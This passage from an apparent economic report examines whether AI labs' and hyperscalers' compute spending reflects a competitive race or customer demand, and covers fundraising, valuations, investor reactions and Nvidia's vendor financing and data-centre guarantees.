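The part with V describes the race and the part with a describes ordinary business. Suppose each dollar of compute brings in 50 cents from customers, apart from the $400 billion prize. Two equal labs would then spend $200 billion each, twice as much as before, and each would get $100 billion back from customers. When a is greater than c, chips bring in more from customers than they cost, so labs would buy them even without a race.

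Revenue figures can't separate racing from ordinary investment. Anthropic's recent gain of about $1.25 in revenue for each extra dollar of compute looks like a return on ordinary investment, but some of that revenue may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI. That portion would be a gain for Anthropic but not for the industry as a whole.

A race can be good for the public. Corchón notes that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many contests, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise a contest in research. Whether a race in AI is good for the public depends partly on risks that Corchón's model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a shared risk of disaster and treats the contest as only one part of the incentive to race.

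Real contestants may also spend more than the formula predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which participants often did. The directors of a large company have better advice than experimental subjects, but nobody knows the value of the prize they are bidding for.

### Why executives say they spend

Executives often defend their spending by comparing the risks of investing too little and too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued much the same in October 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (2025). He added that if Meta built too much, it could use the surplus in its main business or sell it to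 other companies.

A company with no rivals could make the same remarks, even though they sound like racing. Suppose each gigawatt a company lacks costs it $10 billion in lost sales, and each surplus gigawatt costs it $3 billion after resale. The company should keep building until there is a 77% chance that the last gigawatt will turn out to be surplus (10 divided by 13). So a company can have ordinary business reasons to build more than it will probably need, provided the surplus is easy to sell.

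References to rivals are stronger evidence of a race. In July 2026, blue News' *Facebook Group Disappoints the Stock Market* (2026) described Zuckerberg as willing to risk building too much data centre capacity in order to outpace OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta spent just over $72 billion in 2025 and planned to spend up to twice that in 2026.

Alphabet was also defending its position. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that the company announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the day of its October results to counter the impression that it had fallen behind. Pichai told analysts that Google was again "leading at the frontier". In the same quarter, Alphabet invested $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, and it still planned to raise capital expenditure significantly in 2027. Investors worried both that Alphabet might be spending too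 much and that it might fall behind by spending too little.

Demand could explain Alphabet's plans as well. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its backlog, the contracted sales it has yet to deliver, reached $561 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The joint rise in spending since 2023 doesn't prove there is a race either, since a surge of customers would also make every cloud company build at once. Apple, which has not joined that rise, may prefer to rent computing power.

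### How short of compute the labs are

Microsoft provides the clearest evidence of customer demand. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that she had expected supply to catch up with demand, but it had not. She said that revenue could have been higher without the shortage in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, CIO Dive reported. In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that demand still exceeded capacity and that it had quickly sold any capacity it added. Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in the following quarter, according to *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026).

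Executives have a reason to tell nervous shareholders that demand is unlimited, so prices are better evidence of demand than their statements. In July Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice. Zuckerberg said the same day that Meta had many offers for its compute at a "meaningful premium" over what it had paid, according to The Business Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg defends AI bets to sceptical investors* (2026). A company that can resell its chips at a profit hasn't yet bought too many. But Meta had not become a large seller. It used a substantial part of its compute to train its own models and was renting additional compute from neoclouds.

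The shortage is real, but some of the customers are labs that may be racing. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, or 25% without OpenAI, so OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the increase. If OpenAI orders compute to stay ahead of Anthropic, Microsoft still records the orders as customer demand. But other customers supply most of Microsoft's cloud revenue, and they accounted for all of the growth in its backlog between March and June.

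Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had consistently operated with less compute than its customers wanted. Yet it used most of its compute for research and internal purposes, even though paying customers brought in far more than they cost to serve. It could have served more of them by moving chips out of research. It evidently judged that better models were worth more than the lost sales, partly because customers would otherwise leave for a rival. A lab in this position is short of compute for its customers partly because it is racing.

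On this evidence, customer demand explains most of Microsoft's spending. The argument that spending is driven by a race is stronger for Meta, which has much less outside revenue from AI, and for the labs' research budgets. Alphabet and Anthropic have both motives, and their published accounts don't show how much of their spending comes from each motive.

### What would separate a race from demand

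A fall in demand would help distinguish a race from ordinary investment. Hood said in July that Microsoft would slow its purchases of processors if demand changed. About two thirds of its capital expenditure went to short-lived equipment, mostly processors, which it can order fairly late. A company that cuts its orders when demand falls was building for its customers. If it keeps ordering while rental prices fall and chips sit idle, it probably cares about its competitive position or expects demand to return.

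Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, almost the same as in June, while the company expected its quarterly capital expenditure to rise from $45.2 billion to $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. This is not yet a sign of racing, because Azure's sales were still accelerating and a backlog can stay flat when a company delivers faster.

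A better test would need a rival's spending to change for reasons unrelated to customers, for example because a lender withdrew or a utility delayed a connection. The rival's customers might then move to other labs, so an increase in those labs' capacity to serve customers would be weak evidence either way. Their research compute would be better evidence, because in the contest model a lab that is well ahead would cut back on it when its rival had to spend less, while a lab that does research only to serve its customers better would have no reason to do so. Labs rarely publish the figures this test requires.

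The price that a lab charges its rivals could also help show whether it is racing them. A lab that sells a chip loses the use of it, and if the buyer is a rival that could not have found a chip elsewhere, the sale also strengthens the rival. In a contest between two equal labs, strengthening the rival hurts the seller as much as losing the chip does, so the seller should demand twice what it would accept from a buyer outside the contest, such as a hospital. With five equal labs, the extra charge falls to 25%. If Meta starts to sell its compute and charges OpenAI no more than it charges a hospital for the same contract, that would be good evidence that it isn't racing OpenAI.

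## How share prices and investor demand turn into compute

An AI company has to pay for much of its compute before the compute earns anything. A high share price helps only if the company uses it to sell new shares, borrow on better terms or pay its staff in shares. The company receives nothing when investors trade existing shares with each other.

### What a higher valuation buys

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners are left with a smaller fraction of the company. This is called dilution. Labs usually quote a post-money valuation, which is the company's value including the cash it has just raised. The new investors' fraction is the money raised divided by that valuation.

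Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so the new investors got 7.9% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May, it could have raised the same $30 billion by selling only 3.1%, or $76 billion by selling 7.9%. The extra $46 billion would rent about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year at the roughly $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025.

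Dilution doesn't in itself make existing shareholders poorer. Anthropic's owners held all of a $350 billion company before the February round and 92.1% of a $380 billion company after it, a stake still worth about $350 billion. They lose only if Anthropic sold the new shares too cheaply or spends the money on something worth less than it costs.

A higher valuation also makes borrowing easier, because a company worth far more than it owes can sell shares to repay its lenders. A debt of $50 billion is 27% of the value of a company worth $183 billion, but only 5% of the value of one worth $965 billion. Lenders can't rely completely on such sales, since share prices tend to collapse just when a company has trouble paying.

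Some loans depend directly on the share price. The holder of a convertible note can swap the loan for shares, and an investor who expects the shares to rise will accept a lower interest rate in return. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operations lost only $693 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* traces $72.4 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar instruments.

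Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for 100 million shares, then worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the loan is worth $5 billion. Accounting rules count the extra $4 billion as a loss for the company, even though it has paid nobody. Anthropic's enormous loss came mostly from its rising valuation, so it is a poor guide to what the company spent on compute.

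If a lab gives a researcher $2 million in shares instead of cash, it keeps $2 million that it could spend on chips. For the same pay, it also hands over 61% fewer shares at a valuation of $965 billion than at $380 billion. Researchers will value shares more if they can easily sell them. Anthropic's initial public offering made its shares easier to sell, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz expected it to enrich many employees (*Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*).

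### What the labs have raised

In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. When it went public in November 2026, it raised $91.6 billion from the public offering and about $26 billion more from chip makers and cloud companies that bought shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). Mascarenhas and Lipschultz put its value at roughly $1.5 trillion.

| Date | Lab | New money | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
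|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn (committed) | $852bn | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6bn | about $1.5tn | about 8% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | about $11bn (first part of a round) | $1.25tn | 0.9% |

Anthropic sold 7% or 8% of itself each time it raised money, but the amount it raised grew ninefold. Sales growth explains most of the rise in its valuation during 2026. In February investors valued it at 27 times its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion. By May run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion, and the multiple had fallen to 21. At the flotation the multiple was about 22, measured against third-quarter revenue.

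Strong investor demand still brought Anthropic an extra $20 billion at its flotation, roughly what it had spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. The company had planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of the range. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic then sold 956 million at $83, raising $79 billion. That total excludes another 147 million shares that the banks running the sale bought under an option.

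OpenAI (2026) announced its $122 billion round in March and described durable access to compute as the strategic advantage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon promised $50 billion of the total, but that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $86 billion when it went public in June 2026.

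A lab can raise money well before it spends it on compute. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash, equal to 80% of everything it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It held this much partly because much of the money had arrived that year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was also nearly twice its compute bill, so investors had paid for little of the compute it was using by then.

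Their money matters more for compute that Anthropic has promised to rent later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. A cloud company takes a large risk if it builds for a tenant with little cash, so Anthropic's reserves probably helped it win the contracts, under which the cloud company buys the chips. But Anthropic's cash and investments in June covered only about a sixth of the $800 billion. Adding the proceeds of the flotation brings this to just under a third, and the rest must come from customers or future investors.

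### How hyperscalers moved from cash to bonds

Alphabet shows how quickly a very profitable company can start to need outside money. In the third quarter of 2025 it had $24.6 billion left over after capital expenditure. A year later its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. More than half of the $9.1 billion shortfall came from a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine.

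In the same quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, more than four times the gap it had to cover. It finished with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. Alphabet was therefore borrowing by choice, presumably to prepare for higher spending in 2027 without running down its reserves.

The five hyperscalers reportedly issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $14.5 billion per company per quarter, which is plausible given Alphabet's figure. But the total comes from an article in the Italian outlet LaC News24 that also includes a forecast that the companies will pay about 11% interest on their borrowing in 2027. That rate is hard to believe for borrowers with such strong credit. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt in late October, and Microsoft easily found buyers for a $25 billion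 bond issue that month.

Hyperscalers will probably need more outside money. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites an equity analyst who expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. That spending forecast looks low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and analysts' consensus for 2027 already add up to nearly $1.8 trillion before any spending in 2028.

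### Whether investors push spending up or hold it back

If investors wanted ever more spending, share prices should rise when companies announce it. The record is mixed.

| Day | Company | Share price | Spending plans | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | fell as much as 14% during the day | "notably larger" in 2026 | $16bn tax charge |
| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | rose as much as 6.2% during the day | 2025 forecast raised from $85bn to as much as $93bn | cloud revenue up 34% |
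| 23 July 2026 | Alphabet | fell 7.1% | 2026 forecast raised from at most $190bn to $195–205bn | investors doubted the payoff |
| 30 July 2026 | Meta | fell nearly 8% | low end of 2026 forecast raised | weak sales forecast |
| 30 July 2026 | Microsoft | company gained $450bn in value | unchanged, apart from accounting | fastest cloud growth in four years |
| 29 October 2026 | Alphabet | fell 12.6% | 2026 forecast unchanged, significant increase in 2027 | weak advertising sales |

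A share price responds to everything in an announcement that investors hadn't expected. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares closed down 12.6%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends lower as Alphabet revenue miss revives AI capex jitters*, and Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) confirms how unusual the fall was. The Business Times links it to disappointing revenue and faster cash burn. The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) stresses weak search and advertising sales, which fed fears that AI would damage Alphabet's main business. Since Alphabet hadn't raised its 2026 forecast that day, its largest fall on record is weak evidence that investors punish spending.

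Meta and Alphabet offer a better comparison, because both promised more spending on the same evening in October 2025. Alphabet could sell any surplus compute to its cloud customers, and its backlog of cloud contracts had almost doubled in 18 months. The Spokesman-Review points out that Meta had no cloud business, so a mistake would cost it more. Meta's tax charge and a planned bond sale of at least $25 billion complicate even this comparison.

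By July 2026, having a cloud business was no longer enough to satisfy investors. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, told NDTV Profit that a year or so earlier investors had cared about how much capacity a company could bring online, but now they wanted to see a return. Microsoft and Amazon could both show one. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion that week and still pleased investors, because its cloud growth had sped up for the fifth quarter in a row. This suggests that investors don't object to higher spending when they can see customers paying for it.

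Falling share prices have done little to restrain the hyperscalers' spending. After its share price fell in October 2025, Meta planned to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as it had in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace him. Alphabet kept its spending forecast after the share-price fall in July 2026 and promised to spend more in 2027. A Barron's analysis published by Mint in August found that analysts had raised their estimates of the five hyperscalers' 2027 spending by an average of 183% since their first forecasts, compared with an average revision of 33% over the previous decade.

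Alphabet could ignore its share price partly because a fall would have had little effect on its ability to fund capital expenditure. It raised $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. If it had sold the same number of shares after a 12.6% fall in the price, it would have raised about $1.6 billion less, equal to 3% of its capital expenditure for the quarter.

Higher interest rates have a limited effect too, at least on companies with good credit. The Korea Times' *Potentially historic drop for Alphabet's stock drags US market lower* (2026) reports that expensive borrowing was putting future data centre spending under pressure. But if a company borrows the full $40 billion for a gigawatt of computing capacity, an extra percentage point of interest adds $400 million a year, compared with about $6.7 billion a year in depreciation over six years.

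Companies that depend on new money are more exposed. In autumn 2026, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. AI shares then fell sharply, and OpenAI cut back its plans. By November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected the round to reach at most $20 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The shortfall of $10 billion to $19 billion equals 20% to 38% of its 2026 compute budget. It isn't yet clear whether OpenAI will rent less compute as a result. Neoclouds are even more exposed, as CoreWeave's high bond yield shows.

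Investors therefore have the most control over labs and neoclouds that need their money soon, and the least over hyperscalers with large reserves. Investors also choose between labs. In June 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) described fierce competition for existing Anthropic shares and reports of weaker demand for OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. A lab can attract investors by earning more from its compute as well as by renting more of it.

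### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors suddenly had reason to think that AI companies were buying too many chips. If good models needed so little compute, Nvidia might sell far fewer. Its market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, which The National still ranked in October 2026 as the largest one-day loss for any US company.

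Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, all major chip buyers, together recorded $78 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025, 89% more than a year earlier. Models were becoming more efficient, as investors believed, but this did not reduce chip orders in the near term as they had feared.

Greater efficiency can raise demand for chips. If a new method cuts the compute needed for each answer by 90%, and lower prices lead customers to ask for 20 times as many answers, total compute doubles. Labs can also use the chips they save to train better models. Competition may also explain the spending, since a hyperscaler that expected its rivals to keep building had a reason to do the same. The episode can't show which of these mattered most, because each would have raised spending.

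The DeepSeek shock is also a weak test of how much share prices matter. Nvidia's shareholders bore the loss, while the companies that bought its chips were still paying for most of them with their own cash. By late 2026, most hyperscalers were spending more than their operations brought in, and labs had committed to spend far more money than they had. A shock of the same size would now hit companies that are trying to raise money, so it could reduce spending even though the DeepSeek shock did not.

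### The feedback loop

Spending on compute may partly finance itself. Orders from hyperscalers and labs raise chip makers' profits, which lifts their share prices. Investors then become more confident about AI in general and put more money into labs and hyperscalers, which order more chips. The loop could also run in reverse, with fewer orders reducing confidence and funding.

The evidence that spending raises suppliers' sales is very strong, since each purchase is revenue for the supplier. Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about 42% of 2025 sales at Arista Networks, which makes networking equipment for data centres.

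Suppliers' share prices usually follow the hyperscalers' spending plans. Shares in the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix recovered in July 2026 after the hyperscalers confirmed or raised their plans. Mint reports that five companies with high exposure to AI spending returned an average of 100% between January and August, although analysts who pick such companies partway through a boom are likely to notice the ones that have already risen. But Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% in November, the day after it reported better earnings than analysts expected.

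It is much less certain whether confidence in chip makers spreads to the companies that buy the chips. OpenAI's smaller round suggests that a general fall in AI shares can reduce funding for labs. But Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range in a week when the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 4.4%. Investors evidently had more confidence in the sellers of equipment than in the buyers, since those five suppliers doubled in value while shares in the five hyperscalers lost an average of 3.6%.

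Estimates of how much additional funding becomes additional compute are mostly conjecture. Labs say they raise money partly for compute, but Anthropic still held most of its money in June, and hyperscalers raised their spending even when their shares fell. Suppose each extra dollar of spending leads investors to provide k more dollars, which companies also spend. The original dollar then produces 1 / (1 − k) dollars of spending in total, or $1.25 if k is 0.2 and $2 if k is 0.5. There is no good estimate of k, but it is probably lower for a hyperscaler with large reserves than for a lab that must raise money every few months.

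Customer payments can also sustain spending without the loop. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues in Mint that worries about AI spending are probably overblown, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's growing revenue shows that people will pay for their services. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose revenue did not cover its compute budget. The loop can also bypass the stock market when a chip maker invests its own profits in a lab, as Nvidia did when it agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares.

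## When chip makers finance their own customers

In vendor financing, a seller helps a customer buy its goods by lending to the customer, investing in it or providing a guarantee for it. Plane makers and department stores have long done this, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t*. Nvidia now does it on a very large scale. In the nine months to October 2026, it spent $58 billion on shares in other companies, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier, and it had guarantees of up to $118 billion, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting.

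The press often calls these arrangements circular deals, which makes them sound like sham sales, where the seller reports revenue although nobody has really bought anything. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) describes how companies such as Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network operator, paid another company for services while that company agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value. The telephone equipment maker Lucent counted $452 million of equipment as sold when it had only been sent to distributors, according to *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025).

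Nvidia's customers receive real chips and run them, and Tunguz found no evidence that Nvidia had manipulated its accounts. But even a genuine sale can lead investors to overestimate demand if the customer could afford the chips only with the seller's help.

### Where $10 billion goes

In September 2025, NewStreet Research estimated that Nvidia would get $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments for every $10 billion it invested in OpenAI. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* uses the same two figures for a gigawatt of computing capacity, which costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total.

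Suppose a lab sells Nvidia $10 billion of shares and buys $35 billion of Nvidia's chips. The lab still needs $25 billion for the chips and another $15 billion to $25 billion for the building, power equipment and everything else. That money has to come from other shareholders, lenders, the lab's customers, or a cloud company that buys the chips and rents them to the lab. Nvidia's $10 billion covers 29% of the price of the chips and at most a fifth of the cost of the whole project.

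| | Pays | Gets | Loses if the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $10bn for shares, about $9bn to make the chips | $35bn in cash and a stake in the lab | its $10bn stake and future orders |
| Everyone else | $25bn for chips, $15–25bn for the site | shares, interest or rent | up to $40–50bn, less the resale value of the chips and the site |

Nvidia books the full $35 billion as revenue when it delivers the chips. It records its $10 billion investment as an asset, because it holds shares in return, and takes a loss only if those shares fall in value. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia earns about $26 billion on the chips before other costs. If the lab then fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia is still about $16 billion ahead, while the other investors have no chip profit to offset their losses.

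Nvidia could reach the same $16 billion by charging $25 billion for the chips and taking no shares. It would then report $10 billion less revenue and a margin of 65%. If the stake turns out to be worthless, the investment will have amounted to a 29% discount that never appeared in the price. If the lab prospers, Nvidia will have received full price for its chips and made a good investment. Nobody can tell at the time of the sale which will happen.

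It is also hard to tell how much of the $35 billion is new business. A lab that could have raised the money elsewhere would have bought the chips anyway, but if Nvidia's involvement persuaded lenders to put up the other $25 billion, the investment created the entire sale. Only the first $10 billion is circular, going from Nvidia to the lab and back. The Financial Times prefers to call such deals "back to back", since Nvidia gets both the revenue and a stake.

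All of this assumes that the lab pays for the chips on delivery. In 2025 OpenAI planned to lease many of its chips from Nvidia instead, which would have left Nvidia with ageing hardware if demand fell.

### Shares in the labs

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed that most of the money would go back to Nvidia.

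A letter of intent sets out a plan without binding either side to complete it. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had privately criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business. Huang said it was nonsense to suggest that he was unhappy with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that he told a conference in March that the full sum was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI planned to go public.

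Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, for about 3.5% of the company. This was $70 billion less than the amount in the letter of intent, so the letter was not a reliable guide to how much Nvidia would invest.

In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic would run its models on Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt of capacity (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested in March 2026 that the company might not invest in either lab again, according to CTV News. That November, Nvidia nevertheless committed another $10 billion to the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's flotation.

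Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists the other buyers in that sale. Google also committed $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. All seven companies supply Anthropic or make parts for its suppliers, and the shares carry no voting rights. Anthropic already had more than $100 billion in cash, so it probably didn't need this money to pay for any particular order. The suppliers may have wanted a stake in a fast-growing customer and good relations with it.

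### Shares in the chip maker

AMD, which sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, has given customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each. It granted Meta a warrant for the same number in February 2026. Each customer earns its shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price passes set targets.

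The highest share-price target in OpenAI's AMD warrant is $600. At that price the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for every gigawatt that OpenAI had bought. AMD's existing shareholders would bear this cost through dilution, with no cash from AMD, but only after the orders had arrived and their shares had risen a great deal.

American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut, so AMD has to deduct from its revenue the warrants' value, as estimated when it granted them. Nvidia makes no such deduction when it buys a lab's shares. AMD's discount is therefore easier to see, even though both companies are using shares to win orders.

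Customers can also give warrants to their suppliers. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) notes that Nvidia took warrants in return for its earlier guarantees to smaller companies.

### Promises to rent unsold capacity

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion agreement to buy any computing capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. A promise like this works as insurance for a neocloud's lenders. Suppose a neocloud hopes to rent out its chips for $1 billion a year, but a lender fears it will get only $400 million. If Nvidia promises to pay $700 million for the same capacity, the lender can count on at least that much and will lend more. Nvidia pays nothing if other customers rent all the capacity at a higher price.

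Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's support to parents co-signing a mortgage. Kahn reports that start-ups often paid as much as 15% to borrow for data centres in 2025, while established companies paid 6% to 9%, and that Nvidia's backing brought CoreWeave's rate close to the lower range. On $10 billion of debt, paying 9% instead of 15% saves $600 million a year. But the yield on CoreWeave's bonds was back near 15% in October 2026.

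Nvidia now regularly signs contracts like its arrangement with CoreWeave. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, it listed $36 billion of agreements with neoclouds. Under these agreements, the neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to rent capacity on it. The neocloud can take back that capacity if another customer offers a better rate, and in some cases Nvidia then gets a share of the revenue. Nvidia had also signed $20 billion of leases on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies.

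### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest promise concerns a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, partly on the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese investment company SoftBank controls, will build and own the campus, and an OpenAI company will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia disclosed its part on 17 August 2026 in an 8-K, the form on which American companies report major events. Avcioglu (2026) summarises the filing.

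Nvidia gave SB Energy residual-value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. The guarantees apply to the leases on nine buildings with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, but not to the chips. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready and the lease begins, so Nvidia has nothing to pay under them before 2028.

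Nvidia's payments cannot exceed $105 billion in total. Its exposure rises towards that figure as the buildings open and then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. At Bernstein's June estimate of $15 billion per gigawatt, the land, buildings and electrical equipment for a 5-gigawatt site would cost about $75 billion. The cap is probably higher than this because the guarantees also cover part of the power payments, and because rent has to cover a developer's interest and profit as well as building costs.

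Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI defaults on a lease while insolvent or misses lease payments. If the buildings lose half their value while OpenAI keeps paying, Nvidia owes nothing. *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (Dina, 2026) compares the guarantee to the structure behind a car lease, in which someone promises what the car will be worth. The comparison is only partly right, because Nvidia's promise depends on whether the tenant defaults as well as on the asset's value.

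According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), the signed guarantee for the first building, which SB Energy published in November, doesn't require Nvidia to pay as soon as the tenant misses a payment. The landlord must notify both the tenant and Nvidia, and each then has time to pay the missing rent. Nvidia can also check the claim before choosing whether to take over the lease, require SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can delay this choice for up to a year if it covers certain costs in the meantime.

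Nvidia then pays the difference between the guaranteed minimum value of the lease and what the landlord recovers from a new tenant or a buyer. For example, if the minimum for one building were $11 billion and the best offer were $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. The 8-K left out the schedule of minimum values, so outsiders could not calculate Nvidia's likely loss.

That loss depends on the market for data centres at the time OpenAI fails, which would probably be a bad time to look for a tenant. Suppose the guaranteed minimums total $105 billion and OpenAI has a 10% chance of default. If the landlord recovered 90% of the value, Nvidia's expected loss would be about $1 billion. If OpenAI's failure came with a general slump and the landlord recovered only 40%, the expected loss would be $6.3 billion. State of AI points out that no one has had to find a new tenant for a purpose-built campus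 of this size.

OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. State of AI argues that this clause gives Nvidia almost no protection, because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. That is a fair assessment if OpenAI is insolvent. But a solvent OpenAI might also want to abandon a site it no longer needed, and the clause stops it from leaving Nvidia with the cost.

Each guarantee lasts at most until the lease is 20 years old. It ends earlier if OpenAI terminates the lease as its terms allow or earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia's credit rating in effect substitutes for OpenAI's until then. SB Energy, whose data centre business had not yet earned any revenue, told investors that its ability to finance the campus depended in significant part on Nvidia's guarantee. Without Nvidia's support, lenders would probably have refused to finance the project or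 charged much more.

In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems exclusively, "subject to limited exceptions" that the 8-K doesn't describe. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a 75% margin, that is $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, so Nvidia could pay the maximum $105 billion and still come out ahead, as long as it had been paid in cash for the chips. But Nvidia had also discussed financing OpenAI's purchase of those chips, according to *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If it does and OpenAI fails, Nvidia would face both unpaid loans and a claim under the guarantee.

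Nvidia has an option to support a further 3.8 gigawatts. It also paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, at a 10% discount to the price in any future public offering.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

Nvidia first planned to guarantee all 10 gigawatts of the campus at once, which could have come to about $250 billion, or $25 billion per gigawatt. The August agreement covers about 5 gigawatts of site power (4.25 gigawatts of it for computing equipment) and comes to about $105 billion, or $21 billion per gigawatt. Most of the $145 billion reduction came from covering only half the site. Nvidia can add the other half later.

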